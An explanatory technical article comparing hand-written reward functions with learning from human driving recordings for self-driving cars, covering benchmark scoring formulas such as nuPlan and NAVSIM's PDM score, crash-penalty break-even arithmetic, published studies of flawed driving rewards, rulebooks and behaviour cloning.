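# Learning to drive from human driving data, compared with hand-written reward functions for safety, speed and comfort

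## What a driving system must decide, and two ways to tell it how

A self-driving system is the combination of sensors and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car with little or no help from a person. Part of its work is perception, which means finding the lanes, other cars and pedestrians. The rest is deciding, many times a minute, where the car should go next and how fast. Engineers have two broad ways of telling the system which decisions are good. They can write a formula that scores driving, known as a reward function, or they can train the system on recordings of people driving.

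A self-driving car comes up behind a delivery van parked half on the kerb in a two-way street, while another car approaches from the opposite direction. The self-driving car can stop and let the other car through, accelerate hard to get round the van early, or hold its speed and pull back in just ahead of the oncoming car. Stopping is the safest option, although a driver behind may not expect it, and it adds perhaps ten seconds. Accelerating avoids the delay and leaves a decent gap, but it presses the passengers into their seats. Holding speed is quick and smooth but leaves too small a gap. No option is best for safety, speed and comfort at once, so the system needs some way of ranking the options.

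### Putting numbers on safety, speed and comfort

A common set of definitions comes from nuPlan, a public benchmark that scores how planning software handles recorded traffic situations. To measure safety, nuPlan records a collision when the box around the car overlaps the box around another road user, and counts it in the score only if the car is at fault (*Sequence of Expert*, 2025). Collisions are rare, so testers also measure the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to hit each other if both kept their present speed and heading. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets the minimum at 0.95 seconds. For two cars approaching each other at 50 km/h each, that is a gap of about 26 metres.

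Time to collision does not account for close passes. A car that clears the van's mirror by ten centimetres is not on course to hit anything, so its time to collision indicates no danger. *NuPlan* (2021), the first paper on the benchmark, therefore also proposed measuring the car's speed relative to another road user as it passes, judged against the distance between them.

In this literature, speed mostly means progress along the route. nuPlan measures it as the distance the software covers divided by the distance the human driver covered in the same situation. *Driving is a Game* (2025) adds that the ratio is capped at 1, so the software gains nothing by going farther than the human, and that anything below 20% of the human's progress brings the whole score to zero. The 2022 paper's progress test is much less demanding. It requires the car to gain more than one metre towards its goal and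 to stay within four metres of the route, so a car could pass by creeping up to the van and stopping.

Comfort depends on acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The 2022 paper allows forward acceleration up to 2.40 m/s², enough to go from zero to 50 km/h in about six seconds, and braking up to 4.05 m/s². It caps jerk along the direction of travel at 4.13 m/s³, so a car must take about a second to reach the braking limit.

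People also want a car to drive simply and predictably, which is harder to define. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) includes "not changing lanes too often" among the things a motorway driver cares about. A car could weave through traffic constantly without exceeding the limits on acceleration and jerk, but it would annoy other drivers, who would have to guess what it will do next.

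Someone then has to combine the measures. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, does it with a formula that Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, reproduce:

score = N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P) / 12

N is for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault and D for staying on the drivable road. Both multiply everything else, so a crash wipes out the score. T stands for time to collision, C for comfort and P for progress. Here is how the three ways past the van come out, with invented but plausible values and no crash in any of them:

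| Option | T | C | P | Score | Score if comfort counts 4 instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Accelerate hard | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Hold speed, tuck in close | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The car should accelerate hard under the published weights but wait if comfort has a weight of 4, so its decision on the same street depends on a number somebody picked. The first nuPlan paper openly left undecided whether the main score should be a weighted sum, a weighted sum of violations beyond some threshold, or a strict hierarchy, and invited other researchers to help settle it.

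### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

A few terms recur from here on. They follow the usage of Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, with small simplifications. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the car senses into what it does next. A trajectory is the path and speeds of the car over a stretch of time. A reward function gives each moment of driving a number, higher for better; a cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole drive. Engineers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number no larger than 1:

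return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash ten seconds ahead counts for only 37% as much as the same crash now.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to increase its return, making actions that led to higher reward more likely. Early attempts include many crashes, so this training happens mostly in simulation.

A demonstration is a recording of a person driving, including what was around the car and what the driver did. Imitation learning is any method that trains a policy from demonstrations, and it has two main branches. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to predict the driver's action or path directly. Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function under which the observed driving would be a good choice, then looks for a policy that does well by that reward. The two ways of instructing a car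 therefore overlap, since a reward function can also be learned from recordings. When engineers choose its terms and weights themselves, it is a hand-written reward.

### Where each one enters the system

How a reward or a demonstration takes effect depends on the design of the rest of the software. A modular system splits driving into stages, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists as sensing, perception, prediction of what others will do, planning, and control of the steering and pedals. The hand-written trade-off between safety, speed and comfort is typically a cost function in the planning stage. The planner generates candidate trajectories (stay behind the van, go round it early, go round it late), computes the cost of each and picks the one with the lowest cost. It does this while the car is driving, so an engineer can change the car's behaviour by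 changing a weight, without retraining anything. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the difficulties of designing rewards also apply to these planners. Engineers can use demonstrations at this stage too, either to set the weights of the cost function or to train a network that replaces only the planner.

*Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021) criticises the division into stages, arguing that planning and prediction are hard to separate because what the car does changes what the others do. Whether the oncoming driver slows down, for example, depends partly on whether the car pulls out from behind the van. The paper also calls rule-based behaviour planners a "highly engineered expert system", a kind of software well known to be brittle.

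An end-to-end system replaces the stages with one network that maps sensor data to a trajectory or to the controls. The idea dates back to a 1989 system trained to steer from camera images. During training, the network can learn to reproduce demonstrations or, through reinforcement learning, to increase a reward. Either way, the balance between safety, speed and comfort is spread across the trained network's parameters, and nobody can identify a single one that sets the weight of comfort. Bad decisions are also harder to trace to their cause in such a system, as Kapse points out. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes intermediate designs, such as UniAD, that keep recognisable stages for perception, prediction and planning but train them together.

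Whether a person supervises the car is a separate matter. In driver assistance, the software steers and brakes while someone in the driver's seat watches the road and takes over when it errs. People usually mean this by "autopilot", and Tesla sold its driver assistance under that name. In driverless operation, no one in the car has that duty, and the driver's seat may be empty. The same policy could in principle serve for both, but a poor trade-off has different consequences in each. If an assisted car waits too long behind the van, the person at the wheel can press the accelerator. A driverless car has to get past the van by itself or stay where it is. Because an assisted car's crash record reflects both the software and its supervisor, it is weaker evidence of what the software would do alone.

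### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In open-loop testing, the tester feeds the policy a recording and measures how far the trajectory it proposes at each moment is from the one the human driver took. In closed-loop testing, the policy actually drives the car, in a simulator or on a road, so each action changes the input it receives next. Open-loop tests are fast and give the same result every time. Closed-loop tests in CARLA, a widely used simulator, take hours per model, and the results vary from run to run.

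Open-loop error can be a very poor guide to closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues collected published results for seven driving systems. UniAD had the smallest open-loop error, an average of 0.73 metres from the human's path, but the second-worst closed-loop driving score, 37.7 out of 100. (The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction.) Hydra-NeXt had the highest driving score, 65.9, with an open-loop error of 0.92 metres. Across the seven systems, the two rankings had no statistically significant relationship, though with so few systems only a strong one would have been detectable.

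The van example helps explain why. Suppose the human in the recording waited, and the policy proposes to pull out slightly early. In the open-loop test this is an error of half a metre, and the recording continues unchanged. In the closed-loop test the car is now half a metre into the other lane, with a view that no careful driver in the training data had, so its next decision is likely to be worse. The open-loop test also penalises good driving that differs from the human's, such as going first when there was ample room. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives both reasons and adds that the other cars in a recording do not react. Open-loop tests can miss discomfort too. *GAD-Generative Learning for HD Map-Free Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that some jerks appear only when the car's controller tries to follow the planned trajectory, and an open-loop test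 stops before that.

Wang and colleagues also describe a result by Li and colleagues, in which a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, matched the best open-loop scores on a standard dataset. In a recording, the human brakes for the van, and the network correctly predicts a stop from the falling speed. If the network were driving, none of its inputs would indicate when to start braking.

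The choice of test matters even more for the balance between safety and speed. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for motorway work zones, ran two planners in closed loop and found their driving scores only 0.02 apart, although one got its score by driving more aggressively and the other by committing fewer infractions. Open-loop replay cannot show that difference, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

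Newer open-loop scores match closed-loop results more closely. NAVSIM's formula checks the proposed trajectory for crashes, progress and comfort, while older tests measured only its distance from the human driver's trajectory. Wang and colleagues found that it ranked eight systems almost as a closed-loop test did (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision score of the eight and came third on NAVSIM's formula but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower closed-loop rank to penalties for driving too slowly. That may be right, but they also say that the closed-loop test used in this comparison had a relaxed time limit and counted slow driving separately, so their explanation needs more support.

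A closed-loop score is not conclusive either, because the simulated traffic may behave in ways real drivers would not, as *DriveE2E* (2025) points out. *DriveE2E* addresses this by having the other cars follow their recorded paths while the tested car moves freely, but this means an oncoming car will not brake in response to the tested car.

### The case for showing and the case for writing

The argument for demonstrations is that people can show a balance they cannot write down. Abbeel and Ng say that they can both drive, but that neither could confidently state how much following distance should count against speed, or speed against staying in the middle lane. They grant that the true reward may be easy to name in English (perhaps "personal happiness"), but no one knows how to compute it from the positions of cars. In practice, engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right.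 Teenagers learn to drive without being given weights, and a driver who waits behind the van in one street and goes first in the next shows how much comfort counts in each case without having to put a number on it.

The argument for written rewards is that people can read a rule, check it and change it. For example, *Shift & Drift* (2026) adapted nuPlan's scoring to denser traffic than that of the original North American recordings by raising the jerk limit from 4.13 to 6.0 m/s³, leaving the scoring equations unchanged. To check the change, the paper scored the human drivers in the new recordings under the default limits, and concluded that those limits would have penalised reasonable driving. A network trained only on recordings has no such limit to edit. Changing how much jerk the network's driving produces means finding different recordings, or weighting them differently, and training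 again.

Abbeel and Ng themselves acknowledge another advantage of rewards. They write that reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that a reward is the most succinct and transferable way to define a task. They therefore set out to infer a reward from driving, where most earlier researchers had copied the driver's actions. A rule that is open to inspection can still be a bad one. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran eight simple checks on published reward functions for driving and found flaws in nearly all of them.

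## Writing the reward by hand: how the weights set the balance, and where they fail

A hand-written reward for driving is usually a weighted sum. Engineers pick a few things to measure, multiply each by a weight and add up the results:

reward = a × progress − b × collision − c × rule violations − d × discomfort

A computer evaluates the sum at every time step, often ten times a second. The weights determine how much of a gain in one term offsets a loss in another. If a metre of progress adds 1 point and a sharp jolt subtracts 3, accepting the jolt raises the total whenever it gets the car more than three metres further.

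Engineers also have to choose how to measure each item, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found no standard way of doing it. The simplest collision term subtracts a fixed penalty, which is the same for a scrape at walking pace as for running over a pedestrian. One remedy is to multiply the penalty by the square of the car's speed plus 0.5, so that faster crashes get a larger penalty. A penalty that applies only on contact also treats a near miss the same as passing at a safe distance, so other papers add a penalty that grows as the time to collision shrinks. Progress can mean distance, speed or closeness to a target speed. A car rewarded only for speed gets the same reward when it drives away from its destination. For comfort, engineers penalise strong acceleration, jerk or large steering angles. Two of the reviewed papers penalise hard braking, which is uncomfortable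 but necessary when a child runs into the road.

### What a crash has to cost

Suppose a 10 km trip earns 10 points per kilometre, and a crash halfway ends the trip and costs C points. A completed trip returns 100 points, a crashed one returns 50 − C, and a car that stays parked gets 0. If a fraction p of trips succeed, the average return is

100p + (1 − p)(50 − C)

Setting this equal to zero gives (C − 50)/100 completed trips for every crashed one. A completed trip covers 10 km and a crashed one 5 km, so the distance per collision is

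10 × (C − 50)/100 + 5 = C/10 km

The break-even crash rate is the distance per collision at which driving and staying parked receive the same total reward. The car earns 10 points per kilometre, so it must drive C/10 km to offset a crash penalty of C points. With C = 100, a car that crashes every 10 km scores the same as a parked one. Raising the break-even distance to 500,000 km per crash requires C = 5,000,000, as much as the car earns from 50,000 completed trips.

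The break-even rate describes the worst driving that still scores as well as parking, and a trained policy may drive far better than that. Even at C = 100, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 150 points less than a completed one, so the policy should avoid any crash it can prevent by giving up a little progress. C determines how much progress to give up for a small reduction in risk. A manoeuvre that gains 1 point justifies a crash risk of up to 1% when C is 100, but only one in five million when C is 5,000,000.

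A larger crash penalty C is not always better, because reinforcement learning starts with a policy that cannot drive. An untrained policy may hit something every 200 metres, earning 2 points over that distance and losing 5 million. Training makes actions with higher returns more likely, and the highest return within this policy's reach is the 0 it gets for standing still. Once it stands still, it gathers no driving experience, and training can stall there. Cutting C to 100 does not help, because the policy still loses a net 98 points per crash. Its driving would score better than standing still only if C were below 2 points, but a penalty that small would let a policy crash every 200 metres and still earn a positive return.

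Knox and colleagues suggest two ways around this objection. Engineers can begin with a policy that already drives tolerably well, for instance one trained on human demonstrations. They can also start with a small crash penalty and raise it in stages to its true value by the end of training. The low early penalty is then a temporary training aid. In their view, the true reward describes the task, which does not change with the learner's skill.

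A time penalty makes a low crash penalty more dangerous. Many reward functions subtract a little for every moment, to discourage dawdling. Suppose a car loses 1 point for each second it waits and 100 points for a crash, which ends the drive. If the expected wait behind an obstacle is longer than 100 seconds, the car scores higher by driving into it. The 2024 review describes the same failure and attributes it to how the separate objectives are formulated and added up.

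### Nineteen published reward functions

The calculation above follows the method of Knox and colleagues, whose 2021 paper became a journal article in 2023. They examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied 10 closely. They usually had to write to the researchers for the exact reward function. In one of the 10 tasks a collision appeared impossible, which left nine reward functions to test. For each, they estimated the return of three drives: staying parked, driving well until a crash halfway, and completing the trip.

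In seven of the nine, the drive that ended in a crash had a higher return than staying parked. The table gives four of these results, from the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator, the driving systems CIRL and LeTS-Drive, and a study of junctions where buildings or vehicles block the view.

| Reward function | Staying parked | Crash halfway | Trip completed | Break-even, km per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
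| CARLA | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | none: crashing beats parking |
| CIRL | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 | none: crashing beats parking |
| LeTS-Drive | −120 | −516 | −31 | 1.02 |
| Blocked-view junctions | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |

The individual weights explain the results. Every tenth of a second, CIRL's reward adds the car's speed in km/h, and it subtracts 100 for hitting another vehicle. A car doing 60 km/h gains those 100 points back in less than two tenths of a second. The reward also subtracts 100 at every time step in which the car overlaps the opposite lane, so the penalty for one second there is ten times the penalty for the collision. CARLA's reward gives 1 point per metre and multiplies collision damage by 0.00002. If damage runs from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues report, wrecking the car lowers the reward by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

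LeTS-Drive and the junction study passed the test, but their break-even rates are far below any human standard. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated a crash rate for drunk teenage drivers. They took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the effect of being over the 0.08 blood-alcohol limit. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than this. The strictest, LeTS-Drive's, still rated driving above parking for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers, which implies roughly 2,000 km per collision for the teenagers.

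These estimates assume particular trip lengths, speeds and time limits, and they omit the discount factor that nearly all the papers used in training. Police reports also miss many minor bumps that a simulator would count, which makes the human drivers look somewhat safer than they are. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a factor of 2,000. One of the seven failures matters less because the task was a racing video game, where nobody could get hurt. The sample is a bigger limitation because it consists of research policies, mostly driving in simulators, published up to about 2020. It shows what researchers rewarded when they wanted a policy to learn at all, but provides little evidence about the rewards that companies use.

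### Hints, loopholes and missing terms

The comparison of crashing with parking and the break-even calculation are two of the paper's eight checks. Another is for reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that the designer thinks will help, such as staying in the lane centre, as well as the desired outcome. Thirteen of the 19 papers did this, and two more arguably did. Shaping is tempting because an untrained agent rewarded only on arrival learns nothing if it never arrives, while a hint at every time step gives it feedback to learn from.

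A hint can still be wrong in a particular situation. In the racing game, the reward fell as the car moved away from the middle of the track, so the trained cars stayed near the middle where a racing driver would cut the corner. The researchers gave this as one reason the cars did not find the best line. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give room to a swerving lorry. Another reward function gave 0.5 for each overtaking and subtracted 0.25 for each lane change, so a car that moved out to overtake gained 0.25 if it stayed in the outer lane and nothing if it pulled back in.

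Whether a term is a hint or part of the goal is sometimes debatable. Knox and colleagues count the lane-change penalty as shaping, but Abbeel and Ng listed infrequent lane changes among the things motorway drivers want. A passenger who gets carsick when the car weaves would probably agree with Abbeel and Ng. Knox and colleagues accept that the classification is subjective. Their advice, which applies however a term is classified, is to write down the true reward separately from the hints and report how the policy scores on each. None of the eight papers with shaping that they studied closely had done so.

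There is also a way to give hints without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this is true of any extra reward of the form

extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that scores how promising a state looks. Take γ = 1, and let Φ be minus the distance from the lane centre in metres. A car that swings out by half a metre to pass a cyclist pays 0.5 points, and gets them back when it returns to the centre. Over a whole drive the hints cancel, apart from a difference between the first state and the last. An ordinary lane-centre penalty would charge the car for every moment it spent beside the cyclist, and so would reward passing too close.

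A fourth check is for loopholes, which let the trained policy collect reward without doing what the designer wanted. In the standard example, a car that earns points for progress drives in circles to keep collecting them. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that the researchers had removed them during tuning, which would leave only subtler ones, such as hugging the track centre.

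The remaining checks can suggest that a reward function is flawed but cannot prove it. The first is whether a term is missing. A reward that includes progress but not comfort does not penalize violent acceleration, and the 2024 review cites nine papers that leave comfort out. The second is whether the reward counts the same thing twice, as it does with separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs. The third is whether the reward is fully reported. Only one of the 10 papers, the CIRL paper, stated the full reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that ended a drive. These details matter because the discount factor and time step together determine how much a future crash counts. CIRL used a discount factor of 0.9 with ten steps a second, so a crash five seconds ahead counted for only 0.5% as much as one happening now. With the more common 0.99, it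 would have counted for 61%.

Even with a complete list of terms, the designer must still choose the weights, and the terms come in different units. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020, meaning it would pay 1.16 dollars to remove a one-in-ten-million risk of death. If an hour is worth 20 dollars to the passenger in the car stuck behind the delivery van, saving ten seconds is worth about 5.6 cents, which would justify an added risk of death of at most one in 210 million. This at least makes the trade explicit, so people outside the company can argue about it. Other terms are hard to price. For example, counting progress by distance makes a taxi that always stops halfway as good as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, and Knox and colleagues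 say they would much prefer the second.

### Tuning until the driving looks right

The eighth check concerns how the designers chose their weights. All eight teams that described the process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy on it, watched the policy drive, adjusted the terms or weights, and repeated until they were satisfied. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) similarly found that designs in the field rely heavily on such experiments, and that retuning the parameters can change the driving substantially.

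Weights adjusted by trial and error may come to suit the particular learning algorithm, its settings and the length of the training runs used for tuning, and then work badly with anything else. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a very simple simulated world. An agent moves about a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

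Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real goal. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how strongly each experience changes the policy, and ranked them again. The old and new rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order. Changing the learning algorithm changed the rankings about as much in most comparisons. One reward function kept the agent fed for 5,000 to 20,000 of the 400,000 steps in a training run when the discount factor was 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 steps when it was 0.8.

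They also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the same world and choose an algorithm and its settings. Sixteen (53%) submitted a reward under which the best policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked in the easy arrangements, 15 (68%) had rejected a function that did significantly better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

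The 68% figure needs careful interpretation because participants could earn a bonus for the best combination of reward, algorithm and settings, so it was sensible to fit the reward to their own algorithm. The 53% figure is harder to excuse, because it concerns the reward alone and the task was tiny. Most participants were students working for an hour on a problem that didn't involve driving. Professional engineers with months to work would presumably make fewer mistakes, but they would also have to set many more than four numbers.

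The participants' comments suggest a cause that also applies to driving. Most of them rated how good each situation was and used that rating as the reward. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative values for the rest. The ranking looks reasonable, but the agent collects the 0.3 at every step, so the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. A driving reward that pays a small bonus for every second spent at a safe distance behind the van has the same defect. Each of those seconds is good driving, but a car that keeps collecting the bonus never passes the van.

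People design rewards by trial and error, which a computer might do faster. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*, gave a language model a description of the task and the code of a motorway simulator without its reward function. The model wrote several candidate rewards, and a standard algorithm trained a policy on each. The model then revised the best candidate using the results. After five rounds, policies trained on the generated rewards had a success rate 22% higher, on average across three traffic settings, than those trained on the reward specialists had written for the simulator.

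However, success meant only that the car avoided collisions for 40 decisions, so a policy could do well by driving slowly. The hand-written reward stayed fixed during the comparison, while the language model revised its own using measures such as collision rates. One revised function has terms for collisions, speed and keeping to the right-hand lane, but none for comfort, although Han and colleagues mention "safe, comfortable driving" as a typical task description. In that revision, the model stopped using the lowest of the three terms as the reward and used a weighted sum instead, with weights of 0.6 for collisions and 0.2 for each of the others. A crash had previously brought the reward close to zero whatever else the car did, but a car that crashes at the right speed in the right-hand lane now scores 0.4 for that step.

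The experiments used GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, which are several generations old. Current models may well write better code, but they would still tune the reward to whatever measure of success they were given and to the algorithm inside the loop.

### The exchange rates in the PDM score

The NAVSIM benchmark's scoring formula, the PDM score, is a widely used hand-written trade-off. It gives progress, time to collision and comfort weights of 5, 5 and 2 out of 12, and a crash or leaving the road sets the whole score to zero. According to the benchmark's paper, *NAVSIM* (2024), hitting a static object only halves the score. Time to collision and comfort each score 1 if the car stays within the limits for the whole four-second test and 0 otherwise. Progress is the car's distance along the route divided by an estimate, from the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, of how far it could safely have gone.

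Breaking a comfort limit lowers the score by 2/12, and full progress adds 5/12, so one comfort violation lowers the score as much as losing 2/5, or 40%, of the possible progress. Suppose that PDM-Closed could safely cover 40 metres in the four seconds. A trajectory that accelerates hard, breaks the jerk limit and covers 38 metres scores (5 + 0 + 4.75)/12 = 0.81. A smooth trajectory that covers 24 metres scores higher, at (5 + 2 + 3)/12 = 0.83, but one that covers only 20 metres scores lower, at 0.79. The scores are equal when the smooth trajectory covers 22 metres, so PDM-Closed prefers to break a comfort limit if doing so gains more than 16 metres in four seconds. A trajectory loses the same 2/12 whether it exceeds the jerk limit slightly or tenfold.

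A time-to-collision violation loses as many points as making no progress in the scene. This is comparatively strict, but the penalty for crashing is light. A car that stands still has no collision, no close approach and a comfortable ride, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58. A perfect drive scores 1 and a crash scores 0, so a policy that drives perfectly in seven scenes out of 12 and crashes in the other five has the same average as one that never moves. If each scene has 40 metres to cover and each crash happens halfway, that policy crashes once every 76 metres on average.

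The comparison is slightly unfair because the benchmark's designers wanted to rank planners on short, difficult scenes. They report collisions separately and never offered the score as a standard of acceptable risk. The comparison matters more when developers use the score as a training reward, because a 1% higher chance of crashing in a scene then reduces the reward about as much as losing one metre of progress.

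The weights come from PDM-Closed and a 2023 competition on the nuPlan benchmark. *NAVSIM* calls them reasonable and robust because equal weights would have left the top three in its own 2024 competition unchanged. That is weak evidence about the comfort weight. The five learned planners in the paper's main comparison all scored at least 99.8% on comfort, so its weight could hardly affect their order. But the comfort weight could matter a lot to a planner that uses the formula to choose between a smooth trajectory and a rough one.

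Human drivers also fall short of full marks, scoring 94.8 out of 100, mainly because they cover only 87.5% of the distance the formula treats as safely possible. Their score would be lower if the designers had not removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 80, partly to filter out errors in the data. The shortfall could mean that people drive too slowly, or that they slow down for reasons the formula leaves out.

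The first version of the score also left out traffic lights, so running a red light cost nothing unless it led to a crash or a close approach. A later version, the extended PDM score, fills this gap. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives its formula:

score = collisions × road × direction × lights × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × comfort + 2 × extended comfort) / 16

Driving in the wrong direction or through a red light now multiplies the whole score by a penalty factor, as a crash does. One comfort violation still lowers the score as much as losing 40% of the possible progress, but there are two comfort terms, and failing both is equivalent to losing 80%. In the example above, the rough 38-metre trajectory has a higher original score than the smooth 20-metre one. If the rough trajectory fails both comfort terms, its extended score is 0.73, below the smooth one's 0.84.

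The extended version also gives a planner full marks on any term that the human driver violated in the same scene, according to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026). If the human crossed the line to get round a parked van, the planner may cross it too. This is a sensible fix for overly rigid rules, and it brings demonstrations back into a hand-written score. But the exception covers the whole term, so if the human braked a little too hard, the planner loses no marks on that term however hard it brakes.

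The formula also works only scene by scene, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying it to averages over a whole dataset. With the published averages for TransFuser, one of the planners tested in *NAVSIM*, the formula gives 80.1, while the actual score is 84.0. The actual score is higher because failures tend to occur together in the same scenes, and a scene that already scores zero cannot lose more points.

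### Ranking the rules instead of weighing them

Engineers could keep progress from outweighing a crash by ranking the rules instead of weighting them. In 2019 Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks, in which each rule measures how badly a trajectory violates it and the rules have an order of priority. Suppose a strict order puts people first, property second, traffic law third, and progress and comfort last. The planner then compares two trajectories on harm to people and moves to the next rule only if they tie. No amount of progress can make up for an injury, and nobody has to decide whether C should be 100 or 5,000,000. A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked relative to each other.

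The PDM score partly follows this approach. Its multipliers put avoiding crashes above everything else, and weights balance the remaining goals. Unlike a rulebook, it gives the same zero to every at-fault collision with another road user, so when a crash is unavoidable, it does not favor hitting a car over hitting a pedestrian.

Strict ranking also causes problems. If the rule against crossing the centre line ranks above progress, the car waits behind a van parked in its lane until the van's driver comes back. Engineers can add an exception for obstacles, then others for roadworks and emergency vehicles, but the list becomes long and brittle.

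Risk is a deeper problem for ranking, because every moving car has some chance of hitting someone and a parked car has almost none. A planner that puts the probability of injury first, and treats even the smallest difference as decisive, would stay parked. The usual fix is to treat all risks below some threshold as equal, but choosing that threshold is much like choosing C. Ranking still has an advantage, since a limit on the probability of injury is easier to understand and debate than a penalty of 5,000,000 points. For mild conflicts, such as slightly firmer braking against a two-second delay, people do seem to trade one for the other, and weights describe that better than ranks.

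### PDM-Closed, a planner built around the score

PDM-Closed is the best-known success of hand-written scoring. It generates a small set of candidate trajectories along the lane, with different speeds and sideways offsets, simulates each a few seconds ahead, scores them and follows the best. None of these steps needs a trained network. Dauner and colleagues published it in 2023, and the entry built around it won that year's nuPlan competition against planners trained on large numbers of human demonstrations.

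PDM-Closed won partly because of how it chose its trajectories. *NAVSIM* explains that the PDM score is named after this planner, which uses the same scoring function to compare its candidates. The function is a faster reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score, so PDM-Closed was computing roughly its own benchmark score for each candidate and picking the highest, while planners trained to copy people were aiming at something else. It is reasonable to design a planner around the known scoring criteria, and the result shows that a simple search can do this very well. It is much weaker evidence that the car drives as people would want, because the same formula was used to choose the trajectories and to score them.

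A similar overlap affects the evidence for the PDM score. *NAVSIM* compared the score with nuPlan's closed-loop results for 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners, and found that it matched those results more closely than measures of distance from the human driver's path did. That supports the benchmark's shortcut of simulating four seconds without reactions from other traffic. But the two scores share most of their terms, so they would tend to agree even if the balance between comfort and progress were wrong in both.

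Learned planners have since overtaken PDM-Closed on NAVSIM. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a score of 89.1 for PDM-Closed and 94.0 to 94.6 for DrivoR, a learned planner, depending on how much extra simulated data DrivoR trained on. DrivoR uses only camera images, whereas PDM-Closed receives the true positions of all other road users. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), the benchmark's official scorer still runs PDM-Closed to set the reference for measuring progress.

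The hand-written formula has lasted better than the planner built on it. Hydra-MDP won the 2024 NAVSIM competition and later scored 91.3 on the public leaderboard. It learned to predict each part of the PDM score for many candidate trajectories, then chose among them by combining those predictions with a measure of how closely each trajectory resembled human driving.

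## Copying what drivers do

Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict what a human driver did, so it needs no reward function. Zhu and Zhao describe it as supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its correct answer, in this case the driver's action.

### From a recording to a policy

Suppose a driver comes up behind the parked delivery van with a recorder running. Several times a second, the recorder stores an input, which may be camera images or a map of the lanes and other road users, often with the car's own speed and recent path. For each input, the network learns to predict a target, which can be the driver's steering and pedal movements at that moment or the path the car took over the next few seconds. The recording already contains these targets, so nobody has to label them by hand.

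A loss function then measures how far the network's prediction is from the target. A common choice is the squared error:

loss = average over all examples of (predicted action − driver's action)²

If the driver steered 5° to the left and the network predicts 2°, the squared error is 9. If it predicts 4°, the squared error is only 1. The loss is the average of these squared errors over a batch of examples. The training program calculates how a small change to each of the network's parameters would affect the loss, then adjusts them all slightly to lower it. It repeats this with new batches until the loss stops falling. The trained network is the policy. On the road, it predicts an action from live input, the car carries out the action, and the next input reflects the result.

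The formula contains no term for collisions, progress or jerk, so the policy learns how to balance them from what the recorded drivers chose and how often. Suppose that 10% of drivers pull out round a van when the oncoming car is four seconds away, 50% when it is six seconds away and 90% when it is eight. A policy that follows the more common choice will wait if the gap is shorter than six seconds and go if it is longer. To get the same threshold from a reward function, an engineer would have to find the right weights for delay and crash risk. The cloned policy needs no such weights, and if engineers retrain it on data from a city where half the drivers accept a four-second gap, its threshold moves to four seconds.

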